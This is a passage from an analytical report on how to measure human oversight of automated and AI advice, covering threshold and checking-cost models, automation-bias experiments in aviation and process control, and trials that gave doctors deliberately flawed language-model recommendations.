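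### The best threshold is not always a strict one

A high c can look like laxity. But the best threshold depends on how often the advice is wrong and what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the share of advice that is wrong, L the loss from accepting a wrong recommendation and F the cost of rejecting a correct one. Clara should reject a dose when the expected loss from accepting it is greater than the expected cost of rejecting it. This happens when the evidence in front of her is more than β times as likely to come from a wrong dose as from a right one, where

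β = [(1 − p)/p] × [F/L].

If the two curves have equal spread, the best value of c is ln(β)/d′.

Suppose a miss does four times as much harm as a false rejection. If 20% of the advice is wrong, β is 4 × ¼ = 1 and the best c is 0. With her d′ of 2.12, Clara would catch 86% of the mistakes and reject 14% of the correct doses. If only 2% of the advice is wrong, β is 49 × ¼, or about 12, and the best c is 1.18. She would then catch 45% of the mistakes and reject about 1% of the correct doses. Her discernment is the same in both cases, and she is doing as well as she can in each, but someone who looked only at the catch rates would think she had lost half her judgment. This shift in c may account for part of the prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

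*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) and *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) both use this model to study how responsibility is divided between people and warning systems. The 2023 paper adds that a person with a warning system does best with two thresholds for deciding there is a problem, a lower one when the system gives an alert and a higher one when it does not.

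Suppose 2% of prescriptions contain a dangerous drug combination, and checking software flags 90% of these and 5% of the safe prescriptions. The chance of a dangerous combination is about 27% when the software raises an alert and about 0.2% when it doesn't. Without an alert, a doctor should therefore want much stronger evidence before she treats a prescription as dangerous than she would have wanted without the software. Some of her omission errors will therefore come from using the software well.

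### When checking is worth the cost

So far the principal has had the evidence in front of her, but often she has to get it by opening a chart or repeating a calculation, which takes time. In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, used this point to object to experiments that had called people complacent for missing failures in automated systems. In a passage that the aviation consultancy Aerossurance quotes in *Complacency*, they argue that calling operators complacent blames them for failing to detect signals when poor system design may be at fault. Moray developed the point in 2003, arguing that a miss shows complacency only if the person checked less often than was optimal, and that even someone who checks exactly as often as she should will miss some failures.

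A simple model shows what "optimal" could mean for advice. Let p again be the probability that a recommendation is wrong, and L the loss if the principal accepts it. A check costs k and finds an existing error with probability q. If she accepts without checking, her expected loss is

p·L.

If she checks, she pays k and still suffers the loss when there is an error that the check does not find:

k + p·(1 − q)·L.

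Checking is better when the second amount is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

p·q·L > k.

Suppose a check finds 60% of errors and costs £10 of Clara's time, and a wrong dose costs £500 on average to put right. If 2% of doses are wrong, checking prevents an expected loss of £6 per dose (p·q·L), which is less than the check costs. Clara expects to lose £10 per dose if she accepts it unchecked and £14 if she checks. If 5% are wrong, checking prevents an expected loss of £15, so it lowers her total expected loss from £25 to £20. Checking breaks even when one dose in thirty is wrong.

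The best catch rate therefore jumps from 0% to 60% as the error rate passes that point, not counting errors so glaring that Clara sees them without checking. Her skill, measured by q, does not change. If she knows less about the drugs and q is only 0.1, checking is not worthwhile until one dose in five is wrong.

A check can also lead her to reject a correct dose. If it does so with probability r, and a false rejection costs F, the rule becomes

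p·q·L > k + (1 − p)·r·F.

If F is £125 and the error rate is 5%, a check that wrongly rejects 2% of correct doses still pays, because £15 is more than £12.40. At Clara's false rejection rate of 10%, the check no longer pays, because the right-hand side rises to about £22.

The stakes usually vary from case to case, so a sensible person checks selectively. Suppose that a quarter of the doses are for fragile patients, for whom an error costs £2,000. At an error rate of 2%, p·q·L is £24 for these patients and £6 for the rest, so Clara should check only the fragile quarter. If a tester spreads 20 errors evenly over all patients, 5 fall in that quarter, and Clara catches 3 on average. Her catch rate is 15%, although she has followed the best available policy.

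Planting errors can make a good checking policy look bad. If a tester secretly raises the share of wrong doses from 2% to 20%, checking every dose becomes worthwhile, but the person being tested has no reason to know that. The errors they miss then reflect a level of checking that suited the usual error rate.

The objection is strong against anyone who infers negligence from a low catch rate. One of its weaknesses is that the rule needs the true error rate, but people act on the rate they believe. Aerossurance describes a near miss on the railway near Doncaster in May 2015. A team of track workers had walked back safely from their work site with trains still running, and assumed it would be safe to do the same after lunch. One safe walk was very little evidence about the risk, and someone could have been killed. The team later agreed that complacency had been a factor, which seems right even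 on Moray's definition.

It also matters whose losses go into L. A clerk who approves benefit decisions spends his own effort on each check, but a mistake mostly harms the applicant. He may therefore be better off skipping checks that his employer or the applicant would want him to make. A miss would then be rational for him but still a failure of oversight, and whoever set his workload and incentives would be partly responsible.

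The objection also doesn't show that a person who skips a check for good reasons has judged the case. If Clara correctly decides not to check any doses this month, she is not complacent, but she is approving doses without judging them. Any judgment she uses goes into deciding when to check. A tester could examine that judgment separately by telling her that a new version of the system gets 5% of doses wrong. If she starts checking, her earlier acceptance was probably a considered choice. If she carries on as before, the claim that she had good reasons for not checking becomes much less convincing.

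Some researchers have tried to measure checking against an optimum instead of counting misses. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates how people in a flight simulation should divide their attention when one of several tasks is automated, and assigns a penalty for departing from that strategy. When applied to data from earlier experiments, the model gave larger penalties to people whose automation was constantly and highly reliable. This is some evidence of real complacency, at least in that task. But the model's best strategy was the same regardless of the automation's reliability, whereas under p·q·L > k a more reliable adviser should be checked less often. Whether a person counts as complacent can therefore depend on the researcher's model of the task.

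### What to report beside the catch rate

A catch rate of 80% is hard to interpret without five other figures. The most important is the number of false rejections, because Clara and David differ only in that number. Both false rejections and catches should appear as counts with their totals, so that readers can calculate their preferred measure of sensitivity and see how uncertain it is.

The share of rejections that are right depends on the *error frequency*. Two thirds of Clara's rejections were right when 20% of the doses were wrong. If only 2% were wrong and her catch rate and false rejection rate stayed the same, she would make 16 catches and 98 false rejections in 1,000 doses, so only about one rejection in seven would be right. A report on planted errors should give the error frequency in the test, the frequency in ordinary work if known, and what the principal had been led to expect.

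The *unaided baseline* should cover both the patients for whom the AI's advice was wrong and those for whom it was right. If comparable pharmacists working alone get the right dose for only 12 of the 20 patients with wrong advice, Clara's 16 catches are surprisingly good. Checking a dose may be easier than working one out, or the planted errors may have been easy to spot. If the pharmacists depart from the answer key for 15% of the other 80 patients, Clara's 10% false rejection rate probably reflects ordinary disagreement rather than distrust of the machine.

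Readers also need to know the *stakes*, meaning the consequences of a miss and of a false rejection, and who would bear them. In a simulation, a miss may have no consequences for the principal, so skipping the check may be her best choice there even if she would never skip it for a real patient.

The *time allowed* limits the score. If Clara has one minute per dose and a proper check takes three, she can check at most a third of the doses. With q at 0.6 and no clue about which doses to check, her catch rate cannot average more than 20%. Being more cautious also takes time. When the airport screeners followed the stricter rule, the average time they took to correctly clear a harmless bag rose from 6.8 to 11.2 seconds.

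## Laboratory studies of people monitoring automation

Psychologists were using machine failures to measure human attention decades before people took advice from language models. Airlines had automated much of the cockpit, partly to reduce human error, and pilots spent more of their time monitoring the automated systems. While such a system works, it handles every event, so an attentive pilot and one who has stopped looking leave much the same record until it fails. In a laboratory, an experimenter can program the failure and present it to people with different machines, workloads or training.

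Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) described their results as the first empirical evidence that complacency about automation affects performance. Volunteers flew a simple simulation on a personal computer, steering and managing the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. They were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low for others.

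Volunteers whose routine had constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than those whose routine varied in reliability. The volunteers who had seen the routine get worse probably had more reason to keep looking. But when monitoring was their only task, volunteers detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. This suggests that the misses during the full simulation, when they had other tasks as well, were not simply due to a lack of skill.

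In these experiments, how many errors people caught depended on the automation's reliability and on their workload, both of which the experimenters controlled. This makes it hard to treat a catch rate as a fixed trait of a person. A doctor who reviews 200 recommendations in a quiet office might do well, yet miss many of the same errors on a busy ward. Her office score shows that she can judge the recommendations, but we can't tell from it how often she does so at work.

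### The same events with and without an aid

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick added a baseline of people working without an automated aid. According to Skitka's NASA report on the experiment, eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a point on a map or when a gauge went into its red zone.

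Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always right.

| Type of event | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 ordinary events: correct responses | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
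| 6 events the aid failed to announce: events noticed | 3.6 (59%) | 5.8 (97%) |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction: instructions not followed | 2.1 (35%) | not applicable |

The aid raised omission errors from 3% to 41%. Both groups faced the same six events, so general carelessness cannot account for the gap. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, on average. Only one of them followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. (Skitka's discussion gives 65% as the aided group's accuracy on the unannounced events, but her own averages imply 59%.)

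The percentages in the table's first two rows are not quite comparable, because any response to an unannounced event counted as noticing it, while only the correct response counted for an ordinary event. This probably explains why the unaided students seem to have done better on the six unannounced events than on the other 88.

Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better, with about 89 correct responses against 84. They gave about two fewer correct responses on the events that the aid failed to announce and about eleven more on the ordinary ones. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the results as a reason for concern about modern cockpit design, but an airline that cared only about total errors might reasonably install the aid. For a test of judgment, the drop on the unannounced events is more informative because it shows how far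 the students had stopped watching the gauges themselves.

Overestimating the aid's reliability does not seem to explain that loss. The aid announced 94% of events, and students estimated afterwards that it had announced about 81%, yet they still relied on it. The students who missed more events were more likely to say that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring. People may therefore know that an adviser makes mistakes and still behave as if looking for them were no longer their job.

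### Experts, colleagues, instructions and accountability

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the field, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Automation bias occurs in teams as well as in individuals, and neither training nor instructions can prevent it. Complacency is mainly a problem when other tasks compete with monitoring for a person's attention, as Parasuraman and colleagues had found in 1993.

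A second experiment in Skitka's report tested several remedies at once. It used the same simulation with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, in which one student acted as pilot and the other as co-pilot. The experimenters told some participants that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they must. They told a third group that they must verify, and also explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

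Neither the second person nor the prompt made a significant difference to either kind of error. Participants who had heard about the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for those told they could verify and 3.3 for those told they must. Hearing about the errors had no effect on omission errors. These results are compatible with the review's conclusion, since even the best group followed 43% of the wrong instructions. They also mean that a hospital cannot safely assume staff are checking just because a rule requires it or a second person has signed the form.

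Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which professional pilots had to deal with ice on either the wings or the tail. The pilots made better decisions when an aid identified the problem correctly. When the aid was wrong, they did worse than pilots with no aid, mostly because they followed its advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Their performance suffered more when the aid also recommended what to do.

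Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of computerised aircraft fly scenarios with opportunities for both kinds of error, and varied how accountable the pilots were for their performance. The imposed accountability had no significant effect. In a later analysis of the results, however, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Careful pilots may both feel accountable and check more, so this does not show that making pilots feel accountable would make them careful.

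### Meeting failures in training

Seeing a machine fail is different from being warned that it can. A research group in Berlin tested whether seeing failures makes people check more, using a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The system runs by itself until something breaks, such as a valve or a sensor. An automated aid then raises an alarm, names the fault and suggests how to deal with it. The operator can check the diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and graphs of recent readings, but each appears only when the operator clicks on it and disappears after ten seconds.

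The researchers used the clicks to measure whether people checked a diagnosis separately from whether they caught its mistakes. They worked out which readings a person would need to verify each diagnosis and recorded how many of those readings the person opened. This partly answers Moray's objection that missing a mistake does not by itself show complacency.

In one of the group's experiments, some of the 24 participants encountered false diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that the aid might fail. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not check the system more often when the aid gave no diagnosis. About 21% of all participants followed a wrong diagnosis in the test. Training with failures reduced complacency but did not remove the risk.

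Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, ran the reverse experiment with 23 engineering students. All heard that the aid might fail. During training, about half also experienced two faults for which the aid raised no alarm, and the experimenter told them afterwards how well they had detected faults. In the test, the aid handled the first nine of 14 faults correctly. It then raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a false diagnosis for the last.

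The first silent fault went uncaught in time by 80% of the students who had only been warned and 18% of those who had experienced silent faults in training. At the second silent fault, the rates were almost the same, at 22% and 18%. Experiencing one real failure seems to have helped the warned group about as much as training had helped the other group. Neither kind of preparation protected students from the false diagnosis, which 74% of them accepted, in almost equal numbers across the two groups.

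People therefore seem to learn which function of a machine has failed and watch that one more closely. The students who caught the false diagnosis had been no more watchful when the aid reported nothing than the students who missed it. A doctor who has learned to look for drug interactions that her software fails to flag may still accept a wrong diagnosis from it.

The quick change after one failure also makes it hard to measure an individual's catch rate. With a single error per person, an experimenter can compare groups, but each person's rate is either 0% or 100%. Measuring it more finely takes several errors, and the early ones can make people more alert to later ones of the same kind. The average over a long test then partly measures how people behave once they know something is wrong. It would be sensible to report results for the first error separately, since they come closest to showing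 how people behave when they have no recent reason for suspicion.

### Looking without noticing

People who follow wrong advice may never have looked at the evidence against it, may have looked without noticing the contradiction, or may have weighed that evidence and trusted the adviser anyway.

Skitka tried to distinguish the first two with written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined that they were flying a twin-engine plane when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire, but the gauges showed engine 1 normal and engine 2 failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges.

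On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), participants shown both the gauge readings and the computer's advice averaged 0.01. Most followed whichever source was more reliable. Scenarios about a car and a nuclear reactor gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04. Because people who saw both sources showed no general preference for the computer, Skitka inferred that the students in the flight simulator had probably failed to look at the gauges.

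In the plane scenario, the average covers two groups into which the students tended to divide, one leaning towards the computer and the other towards the gauges. In the reactor scenario, one source indicated that an emergency shutdown was needed and the other that all was well, and people leaned towards the source indicating a shutdown. The average was 0.36 when that source was the computer and −0.38 when it was the gauges. Someone with no bias towards machines may therefore still catch fewer errors when the wrong advice is to act than when it is to do nothing.

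Evidence from the Berlin simulation initially supported Skitka's explanation. In the experiment with silent faults, 80% of the students who accepted the false diagnosis had not opened all the readings they needed. On the first nine faults, when the aid was right, they had opened 49% of the relevant readings on average, while the students who later caught the error had opened 89%. This is good evidence for treating a catch as a sign of independent judgment, because the students who caught the error had been checking more thoroughly from the start.

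But Manzey and colleagues got a different result in a later experiment. They divided 56 engineering students into four groups of 14. One group diagnosed faults without help. The other three groups had aids that diagnosed the faults for them but differed in how much of the repair they took over. The aids gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a false one. The experimenters had again warned the students that the aids were imperfect and told them to check every diagnosis.

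Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the last fault correctly. Among the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed its false diagnosis and 24 (57%) caught the mistake. Catch rates did not differ significantly among the three aids, though with 14 students in each group the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. General distrust of the aids cannot explain the catches, because students with aids ordered the right repair for almost all the faults that the aids diagnosed correctly, which put their false rejection rate close to zero.

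Of the 18 students who followed the false diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to show that it was wrong. While the aid was right, students who later caught the error and those who missed it spent about the same time on each reading. When the aid was wrong, only those who caught the error slowed down. This suggests that the others looked at the readings without taking them in, which Manzey and colleagues call a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect.

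A likely explanation is that, after a long run of correct diagnoses, the students opened the readings out of routine, expected them to agree with the aid, and gave them too little attention to notice that they disagreed. Parasuraman and Manzey's review also gives attention a central role in automation bias. The experiment by Mosier and colleagues provides some indirect support, because its pilots were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Someone who expects a reading to confirm the advice may sincerely believe afterwards that it did.

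The timing does not prove that the students failed to notice. People may slow down after they notice a contradiction, so the slowing does not explain why some students noticed and others did not. A student who saw the contradiction and dismissed it at once might also have kept her usual pace. Manzey and colleagues list this kind of active discounting as a possible cause of commission errors. Lack of knowledge is a less likely explanation, since every student had passed a test on diagnosing the faults and almost all of those without an aid diagnosed this one correctly.

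The 11 students' results show that recording what people open is an unreliable measure of oversight. A hospital that logged which charts its doctors viewed would have recorded a complete check in each of these cases. Catching a mistake is better evidence because the person has to open the reading and compare it with the advice. When doctors miss a mistake, pressing them to open more charts would help only those who had skipped them.

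A tester could find out whether a doctor overlooked a reading or discounted it by asking her for the value immediately after the decision and comparing her answer with the screen. A doctor who gives the correct value and explains why she set it aside has at least weighed the evidence. If she gives the value that would have fitted the advice, she probably never took in the real one.

### Advisers that argue

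The researchers controlled who had an aid, how reliable it was, how much other work people had and what they experienced in training, so they could show that these conditions changed how many failures people caught. The experiments are less useful for estimating how often people miss failures in other settings, because the participants were mostly students who had learned the task within hours or days. The rate of commission errors also varied widely, from about 21% to about 74% in the Berlin simulation.

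The advisers were also very simple. The aid in the Berlin simulation displayed a diagnosis and sometimes a list of steps, but it did not explain its reasoning or answer questions. In both simulations, people could resolve doubts by checking instruments, and Skitka's students knew that theirs were always right. GPT-4o Mini gave a reason for choosing aortic stenosis, and a doctor who asked about the split heart sound could have received another. A fluent explanation might persuade her to dismiss a finding she would otherwise have trusted. It might also contain an error in reasoning that exposes the wrong diagnosis, which a bare diagnosis cannot do. Only trials with language models can show which happens more often.

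## Trials that give doctors flawed AI advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues in Lahore gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on language models, which covered how to evaluate their output critically. For each case, they could use conventional resources and open a recommendation from ChatGPT, using GPT-4o. Half the doctors, chosen at random, got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, while the rest got only error-free recommendations.

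The trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant mistakes that trained doctors should be able to identify. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

| | Error-free advice | Flawed advice in three cases | Simple difference | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
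|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The adjusted differences are a statistical model's estimates of how far apart the groups would have been if they had been alike in other respects that affect scores, such as years of practice. Random assignment evens out such differences on average, but with only 22 doctors in each group, one group could easily be stronger by chance. The adjustment widened both gaps, so the doctors who received flawed advice were probably slightly stronger. Some accounts mix the adjusted and unadjusted figures. LaPresse's *AI in medicina* (2026), for instance, describes the fall from 84.9% to 73.3% as 14 percentage points, though the unadjusted difference is 11.6.

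### How many errors the doctors caught

Neither score measures how often doctors caught the AI's mistakes. The reasoning score combines marks for possible diagnoses, findings for and against them, a top diagnosis and next steps. *Trust or Verify* (2025), the trial's pre-registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, gave the top diagnosis at most 2 points per case in April 2025. The university later registered a scheme that gave it up to 18, compared with 3 points for a list of plausible diagnoses and 3 for next steps. Under that scheme, a doctor who listed the right diagnosis second and noted a finding against the model's choice, but still put the model's choice first, would lose all 18 points even though she had seen part of the problem.

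The score for the top diagnosis is easier to interpret. The scheme allows half marks for a reasonable alternative, but the scores are spread almost exactly as they would be if every answer had earned full marks or nothing. So the doctors with error-free advice named the right diagnosis about 90% of the time, and those with flawed advice about 76% of the time.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole gap comes from the other three cases and is twice as large there, about 29 points before adjustment. If the two sets of cases were also equally hard, doctors who were offered flawed advice still named the right diagnosis about 62% of the time. These estimates would be wrong if spotting one error also made doctors suspicious of sound advice, because part of the gap would then come from the cases with sound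 advice.

Some of those right answers came from doctors who never saw the advice, so they were not catches. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the other 30% got 90% of the affected cases right on their own, those who consulted it got only about 50% right, since the overall average was 62%. If the other 30% got 62% right, so did those who consulted it. What the trial shows about judgment therefore depends on how well these doctors diagnose alone.

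### What the doctors would have done alone

Both groups in the trial could consult AI advice, so it doesn't show how doctors would have done alone. The 29-point gap would be entirely harm from the flawed advice if doctors working alone would have got 90% of the affected cases right, and entirely benefit from the sound advice if they would have got only 62% right. It probably reflects some of both.

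In a trial, Sarah Jabbour and her team at the University of Michigan compared clinicians' accuracy with AI predictions to a baseline without them. Miliard, in *JAMA research*, reports that accuracy rose by 4.4% when clinicians saw predictions from a standard model with explanations, and fell by more than 11% when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model. When the biased predictions came with explanations, accuracy fell by about nine points, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

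If Jabbour's team had compared only the sound and biased predictions that came with explanations, they would have found a gap of about 13 points. Roughly a third of that gap came from sound predictions helping clinicians. The other nine points are evidence that biased predictions led clinicians to worse answers than they would have reached alone, which is much closer to what "lost judgment" means.

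*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a similar result from a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. According to the review, wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline, while correct advice made an accurate decision ten times more probable. The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, because a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold. Shaw and Nave's experiments with wrong AI answers also included people working alone.

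The trial that Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) report in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* is a poor baseline for the Lahore trial because it had no planted errors. They gave some physicians a language model and others only conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians had median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points more than the physicians without it. Most physicians with access to the model clearly weren't copying its answers, and they would probably have scored higher if they had.

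If sound advice had helped the Lahore doctors as little as it helped these physicians, almost all of the gap would be harm from the planted errors. But the Lahore doctors had different cases, a different model and 20 hours of training. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that benefits may be stronger when doctors also receive training in AI. The Lahore doctors may therefore have gained a good deal from sound advice, in which case the errors would account for less of the gap. A third group of 22 doctors without ChatGPT would have provided better evidence than any comparison across countries.

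### Wrong information from any source

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu criticise the trial on different grounds, arguing that wrong information from any source has this effect. A doctor may also settle on the wrong diagnosis after reading a confident but mistaken note from a senior colleague, and that would not be automation bias.

The objection is a convincing criticism of the trial's main conclusion, that errors by a language model induce automation bias. To show that it mattered that the advice came from an AI, the researchers would have needed a group that read the same flawed text under a colleague's name. If that group had done just as badly, doctors might need better habits for weighing any second opinion, rather than special warnings about AI.

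It does less to weaken catches as evidence of judgment. A doctor who approves a colleague's mistake without examining it has also failed to use her own judgment. Wrong facts also differ from wrong advice. If a laboratory mixes up two blood samples, a careful doctor may reason well and still reach the wrong diagnosis. In the Lahore trial the errors were in the recommendations, so a doctor could check them against the case description.

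Language models may still be a special case because they write fluently. The epidemiologist Massimo Ciccozzi and Francesco Branda discuss the Lahore trial in a letter to *NEJM AI*. Branda told LaPresse that people interpret fluency as competence, and that doctors follow AI because it sounds confident. This is plausible, but the trial did not compare fluent advice with terse advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no study that had directly tested whether fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely.

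Jabbour's result comes closest to testing whether explanations make clinicians more gullible, and it gives that worry little support. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by about 11 points without explanations and about 9 points with them, so the explanations protected clinicians slightly. But these explanations were based on images, and a paragraph arguing for aortic stenosis could have quite a different effect.

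### Experience and training

Branda and Ciccozzi also say that doctors with more than ten years of experience were more vulnerable than their younger colleagues. Only 22 doctors in the trial received flawed advice, so any comparison by experience within that group involves very few people.

An older experiment suggests the opposite. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each image and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust in the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* reports the results shown in the first two columns below. The last column is a rough calculation of d′ that counts a correct rating after a wrong suggestion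 as a catch, and a wrong rating after a correct suggestion as a false rejection.

| Radiologists | Right after a correct suggestion | Right after a wrong suggestion | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.2 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.8 |

The three groups' accuracy was within three points of each other when the suggestions were correct, but differed by more than 25 points when they were wrong. A hospital that looked only at accuracy under good advice could hardly have told its best readers from its weakest, which is a good argument for testing people with wrong suggestions.

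The d′ values undercount catches because they leave out cases where a radiologist rejected a wrong category but chose another wrong one. So a value of 0 does not mean that the inexperienced readers were guessing. They corrected about a fifth of the wrong suggestions. Someone who rejected a fifth of the suggestions at random and then guessed another category would rarely correct that many.

Experience reduced the effect in this experiment, but even the most experienced readers were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. These figures do not show how each group rates mammograms without a suggestion, so part of the gap between the groups may be a gap in skill. The readers also saw a long run of correct suggestions at the start, which gave them a reason to trust the system. In Lahore, the cases came in random order, so a doctor could meet an error in the first one.

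Both claims about experience could be true. Radiologists who have read mammograms for years have practised the task that Dratsch and colleagues tested, while ten years in medicine may be poor preparation for six assorted written cases. Still, there is better evidence that experience protects against flawed AI advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with incorrect AI output more often.

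Branda goes further, telling LaPresse that training in AI does not protect doctors and sometimes makes them less vigilant, because it makes them feel competent. The Lahore trial cannot support either claim, because every participant had received the training. Untrained doctors might have caught fewer errors, or more. The trial shows only that 20 hours of instruction is not enough to prevent the problem. Branda's proposals, which include independent audits and compulsory review of high-risk decisions, don't depend on the claim that training makes doctors less vigilant.

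Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) conclude in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions. If so, using a system for a long time and seeing it fail will not necessarily make doctors better at catching its mistakes.

### Refusing bad advice and recognising it

In other trials, researchers have planted errors that would harm patients if doctors acted on them. Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes a 2026 preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, in which 225 physicians made decisions about written cases in neurocritical care. When the researchers steered the AI's advice towards a harmful choice, physicians made that choice in 49.4% of the targeted decisions, compared with 2.0% when the advice was not steered. Only 2 of the 225 physicians detected that someone had manipulated the advice.

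A physician who refuses a harmful recommendation has caught the error even if she takes it for an honest mistake, so the last figure does not mean that physicians caught less than 1% of the errors. They avoided about half of the planted errors. Some may have reached the safe choice without paying much attention to the advice, so the catch rate could be lower than that.

The gap between the two figures matters to people who worry about deliberate interference, because a doctor with good clinical judgment can protect her patient without realizing that the system is compromised. She may reject one bad recommendation, assume it was an isolated error, and keep trusting the system with the next patient.

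Physicians caught fewer errors in an experiment where they edited AI-drafted replies to patient messages. Some drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, and only one participant corrected them all. In a survey, 90% of participants agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. These opinions don't reliably show how carefully the physicians had read the drafts or how safe the drafts were. To tell whether the drafts weakened their judgment, we would also need to know how many of the same omissions physicians make when they write replies from scratch.

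### A warning light from other models

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a possible remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which they could again consult or ignore. This time both groups received flawed recommendations in three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks, plus a numerical rating and a coloured light for each recommendation. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

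Under the plan that Lahore University of Management Sciences registered for the trial, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour of the light. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only if all three ratings were 100%. If the benchmark accuracy was 85%, for example, an average of 80% would give a red light and an average of 90% an orange one.

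The trial tested the two cues together, so it cannot show which of them helped. The coloured light seems more likely to have helped, because half of the recommendations were flawed and a respectable benchmark score would have led doctors to expect far fewer errors. Such a score alone might even have made them trust the advice more.

A doctor who corrects an error after a red light has shown that she can do so when warned, but not that she would have noticed it by herself. The light marked a recommendation as doubtful without giving the right diagnosis or the findings that supported it, and she earned marks for those. The higher scores therefore suggest that some doctors in the other group had the knowledge, or could have looked it up, but did not use it because nothing prompted them to. This fits the laboratory finding that people can open all the right readings and still fail to take them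 in.

The light probably works better on planted errors than on natural ones. ChatGPT may well have been able to solve these cases before the researchers altered its answers, and if so, other models could probably tell that the altered answers were wrong. When a case is hard enough that ChatGPT gets it wrong on its own, the three rating models, one of which was GPT-5.1 itself, may make the same mistake and rate the answer highly. A doctor who has learned to relax when the light isn't red would then be less protected than the trial suggests.

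A doctor might receive 100 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, with a red light on 16 of the wrong ones and 8 of the correct ones. If she rejects every recommendation with a red light, she will catch 80% of the errors and reject 10% of the correct advice. Clara, the pharmacist who checked her doses, had the same rates, but this doctor could reach them without reading any of the cases. To find out how much of the judgment is the doctor's, a tester would therefore have to look at her decisions separately for each colour of light.

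Splitting the results by colour shows that she is just following the light. She rejects every red recommendation, including the correct ones, and misses every error among the rest. Another doctor might reject 14 of the 16 wrong recommendations marked red and only 2 of the 8 correct ones, then catch 2 of the 4 errors not marked red. She also catches 80% of the errors, but within each colour her decisions depend on whether the recommendation is right for the patient. As with any second opinion, the most informative cases are those where the light is wrong, so a tester should plant errors in it too.

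## Experiments with wrong answers, biased recommendations and agent errors

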